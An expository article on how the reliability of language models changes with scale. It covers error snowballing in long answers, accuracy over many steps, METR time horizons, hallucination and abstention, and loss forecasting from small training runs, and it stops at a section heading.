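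As models grew, the share at the start fell by a factor of up to 7, while the relative rise from start to end grew by a factor of up to 39. Multiplying the two columns of Chakrabarti's table gives the share at the end, which the table doesn't include. Here are both shares for the Qwen3 models.

| Parameters | LongFact++, start → end | FActScore, start → end | WildHallucinations, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
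| 0.6 billion | 63% → 72% | 97% → 99% | 89% → 92% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% → 57% | 90% → 95% | 66% → 88% |
| 4 billion | 27% → 49% | 67% → 92% | 59% → 82% |
| 8 billion | 21% → 42% | 42% → 69% | 50% → 87% |
| 14 billion | 19% → 34% | 16% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| 32 billion | 11% → 28% | 14% → 45% | 45% → 85% |

On LongFact++, the largest of the three tests, the share rose by 14 percent of its starting value in the smallest model and by 153 percent in the largest. In percentage points, it rose by 9 in the smallest model, by 17 in the largest and by 23 in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had the biggest rise. But the largest model was still far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the beginning.

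The factor of 39 comes from the biographies and compares the relative rise in the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of unsupported claims with that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model started with 90 percent of its claims unsupported, so its rate could rise by at most 11 percent of that value. The larger model started at 14 percent, so its rate could rise much more. In percentage points, the larger model's rate rose about six times as much, by 32 points compared with 5.

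A fairer measure is the change in the odds of an unsupported claim, which has no such ceiling. On LongFact++, the odds grew 1.5-fold from the start to the end of an answer for the smallest model, 2.7-fold at 4 billion parameters and 3.1-fold at 32 billion. On the biographies, the growth showed no steady trend with model size. These results give some support to the idea that errors build up faster in larger models, but most of the difference is at the small end of the range, and it is much smaller than a factor of 39 suggests.

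The other two tests show less benefit from size than LongFact++ does. At the end of its biographies, the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher share of unsupported claims than the 14-billion one. On WildHallucinations, the share of unsupported claims at the start of answers halved between the smallest and largest models, but the share at the end fell only from 92 to 85 percent. This test used only 48 subjects, so the individual figures are rough, but most of the largest model's advantage had gone by the last paragraph.

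A higher error rate late in an answer can't show that earlier errors caused later ones. Biographies usually begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which are harder to get right, and a model trained on biographies will probably follow the same order.

### Whether one fabrication leads to another

Chakrabarti also looked at pairs of neighbouring claims. To reduce the effect of hard topics, the comparison below includes only answers with at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

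| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The chance that one fabrication follows another fell from 80 percent in the smallest model to 50 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one. If each claim depended only on the one before, a run of fabrications would last five claims on average in the smallest model and two in the 8-billion one. The ratio of this chance to the chance of a fabrication after a true claim still rises steadily, because the second chance fell proportionally faster. Chakrabarti concludes from the rising ratio that each fabrication is increasingly self-perpetuating, but the difference between the two chances has been about 20 percentage points since 1.7 billion parameters.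 When Chakrabarti turned off random sampling on a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio was highest at 4 billion parameters, though it was still higher in the largest model tested than in the smallest.

To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, usually the largest in its family. For each candidate token, δ is the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the stronger model's. The squared disagreement, δ², averaged over the tokens the model might choose, splits into bias² and variance, as squared error did in the previous section. Here the bias is the average of δ, and Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk".

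Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, while the stronger model gives them 99 and 1 percent. The average of δ is 0.14, so bias² is only 0.02. The variance is 0.52, because the model picks the second word one time in ten, and the stronger model gives that word a tenth of the probability. When the model does pick it, the rest of the answer has to fit that word.

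Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, risk and bias both shrank, but bias shrank faster, so risk grew from 31 to 49 percent of the squared disagreement. As with error-incoherence, this growing share doesn't mean that the larger model is riskier. The stronger model, Qwen3-32B, is also an unreliable measure of truth, since about a quarter of its own claims on LongFact++ were unsupported.

### The experiment that cut fabrications

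The best evidence that risk causes fabrications comes from an experiment that ran the stronger model alongside the weaker one. Whenever the weaker model gave far too low a probability to the token the stronger model ranked most likely, the program adjusted the weaker model's probabilities for two tokens. The adjustment kept the models' average disagreement the same but was meant to halve its variance. The weaker model then continued generating text.

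| Model | Unsupported claims without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22% | 9% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 61% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 54% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46% | 12% |

These are cuts of 35 to 74 percent. Answers stayed about as long and contained roughly as many claims, so the models didn't improve by saying less. Settings meant to increase the variance gave no comparable benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models.

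The size of the effect is much less certain. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo figures come from about 20 starting texts per model. The method also needs a stronger model to evaluate every candidate word, and anyone who has that model could use it to write the answer instead. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit, not a practical method.

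A second experiment changed only the words between two consecutive fabrications and prevented the second one in 21 to 60 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Chakrabarti chose cases in which the second claim was already known to be unsupported, so generating it again without changing those words would sometimes have produced a supported claim by chance. In the table above, half of the 8-billion-parameter model's claims after a fabrication were supported without any change, while the experiment prevented only 33 to 39 percent of that model's second fabrications.

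### Following a plan for many steps

In factual writing, a model may go wrong because it lacks a fact or because it has already made a mistake. To rule out the first cause, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

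Without reasoning, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. That implies an average accuracy of about 95 percent per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

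To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When they corrected the whole history, any remaining drop in accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the length of the text. This drop was smaller in larger models, and models above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When they put errors into the history instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, even in the very large models. Increasing model size therefore nearly eliminated the effect of length, but models remained sensitive to their own mistakes. This cleaner experiment supports part of Chakrabarti's argument, although the larger models still completed longer tasks.

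Reasoning made the bigger difference. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering each turn were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may teach models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The models also didn't look back at their earlier totals while reasoning. Deleting old turns helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

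Chakrabarti tested all the models with reasoning turned off, so the results may not carry over to the reasoning models that most people now use for long tasks. Nobody has repeated the study with reasoning on.

In a final test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could add up no more than six when they had to answer directly. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini would make one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 10,000. Their accuracy per step would then be 99.8 and 99.99 percent, a difference that would be hard to detect with a short test.

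Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a model has many possible actions and can sometimes undo a bad one. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. It gives agents a set of mostly software tasks, times people on most of them, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by a forum user called tdko.

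The longer horizon is 5.5 times the shorter one. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, the ratio would be 3.1, as in the table at the start. The actual ratio is higher because tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

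Trying again therefore helps less than an average success rate of 50 percent suggests. If a model had a 50 percent chance of solving every task, five independent attempts and a perfect checker would solve 97 percent of them. If it had that chance on only a third of the tasks, always solved another third and never solved the rest, the figure would be 66 percent.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 percent gives a rough guess of about half a minute. Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, among tasks that take a person about 2 to 30 minutes, the time needed has almost no bearing on how hard a task is for a model, so a small change in ability can move a horizon in that range a long way.

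The 50 and 80 percent horizons have both grown quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that METR's 80 percent horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates. The newest estimates are imprecise, though. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

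In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while ability had improved a lot. Their twelve measures include whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and failing tools, and how much harm its mistakes do.

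The two results are compatible because METR counts successes, while Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from success. Their consistency score for repeated attempts at a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore becomes more useful but gets a lower score. The score can stay flat while agents improve, although the variation it measures is real.

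Agents succeed less often at ordinary work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of this rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google.

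The models in these comparisons differ in training, reasoning and software as well as size, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. They do show that the length of task an agent can sometimes complete is a poor guide to the length it can complete reliably.

### When the whole task has to be right

If a single error ruins the result, only the first one matters. Suppose two models both average one error per 100 steps. If one model's errors are independent, 37 percent of its 100-step tasks will be flawless, compared with 90 percent if the other's errors come in bursts of ten. Errors that cause more errors make a bad answer worse, but they don't make a flawless answer less likely unless the first error also comes sooner.

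The larger models in Chakrabarti's study were clearly less likely to follow a supported claim with an unsupported one. Across all answers, the chance of this was 74 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 23 percent at 8 billion. If those rates held steady, the chance that the next five claims were all supported would be 0.1 percent for the smaller model and 27 percent for the larger, which is too low for a user who needs all five to rely on either model.

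Snowballing matters more to someone who plans to correct the answer afterwards, because one early mistake can spoil many later claims. Going back to the error and deleting what followed is probably safer than pointing out the mistake and continuing. Sinha and colleagues' experiments with edited histories support this, at least for models that don't reason before answering.

Checking a long task in stages can improve reliability more than a modest gain in accuracy per step. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 100-step task has a 37 percent chance of being flawless. If the user divides the task into ten blocks, checks each one and has the model redo any block that fails the check, that chance rises to 90 percent with about 9 percent more work, even if the checker misses one bad block in ten. Without checks, the model would need 99.9 percent accuracy per step to match that.

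The calculation assumes that the checker misses errors at random, but a second language model may well miss the same errors that the first one makes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that they fail independently. Three agents that are each right 90 percent of the time would all be right 73 percent of the time if they failed independently, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

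Some kinds of work are also harder to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that looked finished but needed substantial correction by people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. A program can test whether code runs, but users have to judge work like this themselves, and a longer task gives them more to read.

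## Whether larger models know when they do not know

A user who can't check an answer is safer with a model that declines when it is likely to be wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reported that as developers made models larger and trained them on human feedback, the models avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible but wrong answers.

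### Thirty-two models and three kinds of answer

The study appeared in *Nature* and covered ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Where the developers disclosed a size, it ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. The models answered five sets of questions:

- 3,142 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits
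- 1,570 anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- 2,341 geography questions, such as the largest city less than 98 km from Altea
- 1,544 multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- 730 practical tasks, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order

Zhou and colleagues asked every question in 15 wordings with random sampling turned off. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and admissions of ignorance, but also text that didn't answer the question.

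In one study, researchers called a model reliable when people could foresee its errors and work around them. They asked people how likely an average person was to fail each kind of question, then used the answers to put all the questions on one scale of difficulty. Nearly all the models did worse on harder questions, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model got 60 percent of those right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty only in science.

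The models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. In a second survey, people often accepted the models' wrong answers to questions they could see were hard, even though they could say they were unsure. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better.

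The more developed models were less sensitive to how a question was worded, but some wordings that helped with hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

### Separating size from human feedback

Six sizes of BLOOM and three of LLaMA 2 come in two versions, a raw model and the same model with further training to follow instructions. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the further training, which greatly reduced avoidance and increased the share of wrong answers. This training also seems to explain much of the GPT family's consistency across wordings. The raw GPT-3 davinci was highly sensitive to wording, while later versions with the same 175 billion parameters were much less so.

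Larger raw models gave considerably more wrong answers than smaller ones. Among the models with further training, the share of right answers rose with size but the share of wrong answers didn't fall. Zhou and colleagues also found that as developers used more computation, wrong answers made up a larger share of all the answers that weren't correct.

These results are less damning than the paper's title suggests. If a model gives more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, any given answer is more likely to be right. Raw models' responses often counted as avoiding a question only because they were rambling or otherwise unusable, so a model that starts answering instead has not lost an awareness of its limits. When models with further training avoided a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason, though not consistently. The change can still harm users, because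 they can spot rambling at once but may believe a plausible error.

The ratio can also rise while a model's judgement stays the same. Suppose a model answers only when it has some relevant knowledge, and 90 percent of its answers are correct. Here are its results on 100 questions before and after it learns more.

| | Relevant knowledge on 50 questions | Relevant knowledge on 90 questions |
|---|---|---|
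| Right | 45 | 81 |
| Wrong | 5 | 9 |
| Declined | 50 | 10 |
| Right when it answers | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong, as a share of all not right | 9% | 47% |

The study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. That model unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". A smaller model, o1-mini, spent 103 seconds on a very hard problem and then gave a wrong answer. These examples, which Zhou and colleagues call anecdotal, show that such failures continued but not how common they were.

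Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* cites a 2022 prediction by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the mismatch between what is difficult for humans and what is difficult for machines might diminish over time. The study found no sign of this in models up to GPT-4.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training on text pushes a model to guess even when the text contains no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

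Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removed one mention at random, there would be a 20 percent chance that the remaining text didn't include that person's birthday. The next birthday that comes up is almost like a mention removed at random, so there is about a 20 percent chance that the model has never seen it. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

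A newly trained model imitates its training text, and text that begins to state a birthday usually goes on to give a date. The model therefore gives one too, and for a person it has never read about, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, w is the number of possible wrong answers and n is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the training text in the total probability it gives to the statements it rates as likely. Training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

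If s is 20 percent and δ is zero, the floor for birthdays is 18 percent with 100 million examples. It is 8 percent with one million, because the third term is still large.

This floor is a special case of a more general result, that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The proof uses a test in which half the statements are valid and half are false ones drawn at random from F possibilities. The model accepts any statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/F. Each false statement makes up 1/(2F) of the test, so any that the model accepts is at least twice as common in its writing as in the test. Rejecting valid statements has a similar effect, because the probability they should have received mostly goes to false ones. The model's error rate in writing is therefore at least twice its error rate on the test, minus small corrections.

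The birthday formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same minimum error rate. More text lowers that minimum only if it repeats facts that were rare before, and it may also introduce new people whose birthdays appear once. A better model can reduce other errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. A model can work out this answer from the question, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name.

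The floor applies only to a model that answers as readily as its training text does. A program with a fixed list of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error, so Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. Their proof also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact was anything the source of the training documents could contain, so a true statement missing from that source would have counted as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes the training text contains only valid ones.

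### What tests reward

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests will therefore tend to train it to guess. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how much guessing the tests have caused. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that human feedback has usually penalised answers that sound uncertain.

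Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in each question, give 1 point for a right answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Answering then gains a model points on average only if its probability of being right is above t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

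### The AA-Omniscience results

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that does penalise guessing. The test covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50 percent. Its hallucination rate is the ratio defined earlier and used by Zhou and colleagues, except that partial answers count as not correct.

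Artificial Analysis published these rates in October and November 2026. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These are shares of the questions that each model didn't get right, not of all its answers. The difference matters when models know different amounts. A model that is right on 60 percent of questions and wrong on 24 percent has a hallucination rate of 24/40, or 60 percent. Another that is right on 30 percent and wrong on 21 percent has a rate of 21/70, or 30 percent. The second model has half the rate but gives nearly as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 59 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the first.

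Carbon had a net score of 54 and Opus 5.5 had 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon was right on about 59 percent of questions and wrong on 5 percent, while Opus 5.5 was right on 65 percent and wrong on 17 percent. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 fell short of 100 mostly because the model declined to answer questions. About 93 percent of the answers it gave were right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts.

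Artificial Analysis also includes the hallucination rate in its general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had urged for mainstream tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the 3,000 questions a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent. With those weights, answering one more question improves Carbon's ranking score only if the answer is at least 58 percent likely to be right. The threshold for Opus 5.5 is 84 percent.

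### Confidence and calibration

There may be signs that a model is uncertain even when its answer expresses no doubt. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming questions. The best methods overall asked a model the same question several times and measured how much the answers agreed. For example, if a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, that is a clear sign that it is unsure, even if each answer sounds certain.

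Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower estimated uncertainty by every method they could compare across sizes. This is expected if larger models know more, but it doesn't prove that they are better calibrated. If a model's accuracy rises from 50 to 70 percent while its average confidence rises from 55 to 90 percent, it has become less uncertain but more overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2022, when they found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size in models of up to 52 billion parameters.

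Later training can undo some of this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, again on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report put the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often it was right at 0.7 percentage points before this training and 7.4 points after it. The model's size didn't change, so size can't explain the difference.

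A well-calibrated model can still guess, though. A raw model might give each of many possible dates a suitably low probability and still write one down, and the reader would see the date but not its probability.

### Whether size or training causes the guessing

arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) blames size. The post compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94 percent, with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion and a rate of 28 percent. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard seems to fit this view, since the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. But these models come from different companies and had different training. A rate of 1 percent also says nothing about how much a model knows, because a model that declined every question would score zero.

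Comparing successive models from the same company is more informative. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53 percent, but a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar drop at OpenAI, from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the newer model didn't reduce its errors just by declining questions it could have answered. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token, which may mean it is larger. Its 51 percent isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions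 in October.

Training is probably the main reason that current models differ so much in how often they guess. Size has more influence on how many questions they can answer correctly, and The Decoder reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience tended to rise with size. The best evidence that size itself increases wrong answers comes from Zhou and colleagues' raw models, which had no training in when to decline and which few people use directly. How much size and training each contribute in the leading commercial models remains a matter of judgement, because developers seldom publish parameter counts or say how they trained a model to abstain.

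## How well the abilities of a larger model can be forecast

Developers can forecast a large model's loss quite accurately from small models if they train all the models the same way. It is much harder to forecast what the large model will be able to do, and harder still to predict which of its answers will be wrong.

### From small runs to a large one

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) describes forecasting a large training run in two phases. The developer first uses a limited amount of computation on small runs, then extrapolates from their results to the amount planned for the large run. A common method is to choose several amounts of computation and train models of different sizes with each. For each amount, the loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a very small model has too few parameters and a very large one is trained on too little text. The developer then fits a curve to these lowest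 losses and extends it to predict the loss of the large run.

The Delphi models provide an unusually strict public test. Marin, an open research project, fitted its scaling law to training runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. It then published a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained with 10²³ operations, about 300 times as many as the largest run in the fit. Because Marin published the forecast in advance, it could not pick a curve to match a result it already knew. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description that accompanies one of the models, reports that the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

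Marin also preregistered a loss forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252, and the finished model had a lower loss.

The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven Delphi runs beyond the fitted range, using test texts from many sources. Marin's forecasts were off by 0.018 nats on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149. A program that learned to use each run's settings to correct the Chinchilla fit was off by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run.

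For a model like Chinchilla, an error of 0.018 nats in the loss corresponds to about a twofold difference in computation under the one-sixth law. A forecast of the loss can therefore be accurate even when the estimate of the computation needed to reach a given loss is poor. The near-equal fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, which disagreed widely about computation, included fits to the Delphi runs.

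### Where the fit goes wrong

A fitted curve describes one way of training. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the best losses were within 0.5 percent of the fitted curve, and larger runs also followed it. But the larger runs used the same training setup and test data as the smaller runs, and similar amounts of text per parameter.

The learning-rate schedule often causes errors in forecasts. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a shorter run that finished its schedule on the same amount of text. Mixing the two kinds of measurement distorts the curve. Every Delphi run lowers the rate to zero over its last 20 percent, and the recipe roughly halves the starting rate for a run ten times as long.

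A narrow range of sizes can also hide the curve's true shape. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests forecasts from the five smallest Pythia models, which span only a factor of 20, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. If the corrected Chinchilla formula were exactly right and text were unlimited, a power law with no floor, drawn through the losses at the two ends of that range, would stay within 0.06 nats of the true loss between them. But at 70 billion parameters it would predict a loss of 1.56 instead of the true 1.90.

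A curve fitted to models trained on fresh text may underestimate the loss of larger models once fresh text runs out. In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss, even when the amount of text stays the same. But a real model that goes over the same text many times can memorise it and get worse at predicting new text.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

Developers have to fit the exponents because there is no accepted theory from which to calculate them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for one case, in which the amount of training text limits the model.

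One account starts from the idea that more training text lets a model use words further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. Uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the uncertainty that further context could remove shrinks as n^−γ, where n is now the number of tokens already seen. Both exponents are properties of the text.

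With P training tokens, chance alone produces apparent links with a strength of about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn real links only up to the distance at which n^−β equals P^−1/2, which is n = P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance into n^−γ gives

removable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.325, a hundred times as much text would extend the usable distance tenfold and cut the removable loss to 47 percent of its earlier value.

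Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained from scratch on each improved at close to the predicted rates. Because counting every long context is infeasible, they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, so the prediction isn't fully independent of training. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns the patterns within its usable distance, and it doesn't cover the gain from adding parameters.

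If the theory holds for large models, the exponent depends on the text, whereas Liu and Gore expect better data to change only the coefficients. Measuring the exponent on several very different kinds of text would help to decide which view is right.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump in performance.

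Take a test whose answers are ten tokens long, with a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, these are its scores:

| Accuracy per token | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every token is right, accuracy per token can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 200 questions that need long answers, a model that gets half of the tokens right will probably score exactly zero, the same as a model that has learned nothing.

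The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. A user of the 80 percent model would almost always have to redo the work, while a user of the 95 percent model usually would not. The reply is useful in practice because it suggests measuring a quantity that changes more smoothly than the score.

To forecast task scores, Marin first uses the amount of computation to predict a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability that a model gives to the right option. It then converts that quantity into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Below about 10²¹ operations, the Delphi models' accuracy stayed near chance even as these probabilities improved smoothly.

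The conversion can fail because accuracy also depends on the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 10 to 30 percent and the probability of one wrong option rises from 5 to 40 percent, the model improves on the smooth measure but now chooses the wrong answer.

### How often task scores follow a smooth law

In a 2025 review of published results, Lourie and colleagues found that task scores followed a simple, predictable trend only 39 percent of the time. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) draws on their work to argue that no single formula fits every task, partly because the loss is averaged over all tokens. It proposes training a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) fits separate trends to different kinds of text, such as regional varieties of English, because their losses can start at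 different levels and fall at different rates.

Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Training starts from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that some abilities are nearly all-or-nothing in any one run, and that the chance of a run acquiring them changes gradually with model size. Suppose one run in ten learns a skill at one size and nine in ten at the next. A developer who trains a single model at each size may see a sudden jump, no change or even a decline. The average over many runs would rise smoothly, but few models would score close to it. Marin trained three Delphi models with different seeds at each smaller budget, but only one at 10²³ operations, so the forecasts for that model can't be checked against variation between seeds.

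Better training can make forecasts outdated. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 results to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of initial training. These limits mostly stayed the same as newer models came out, but on mathematical reasoning they kept rising.

### Giving small models hints

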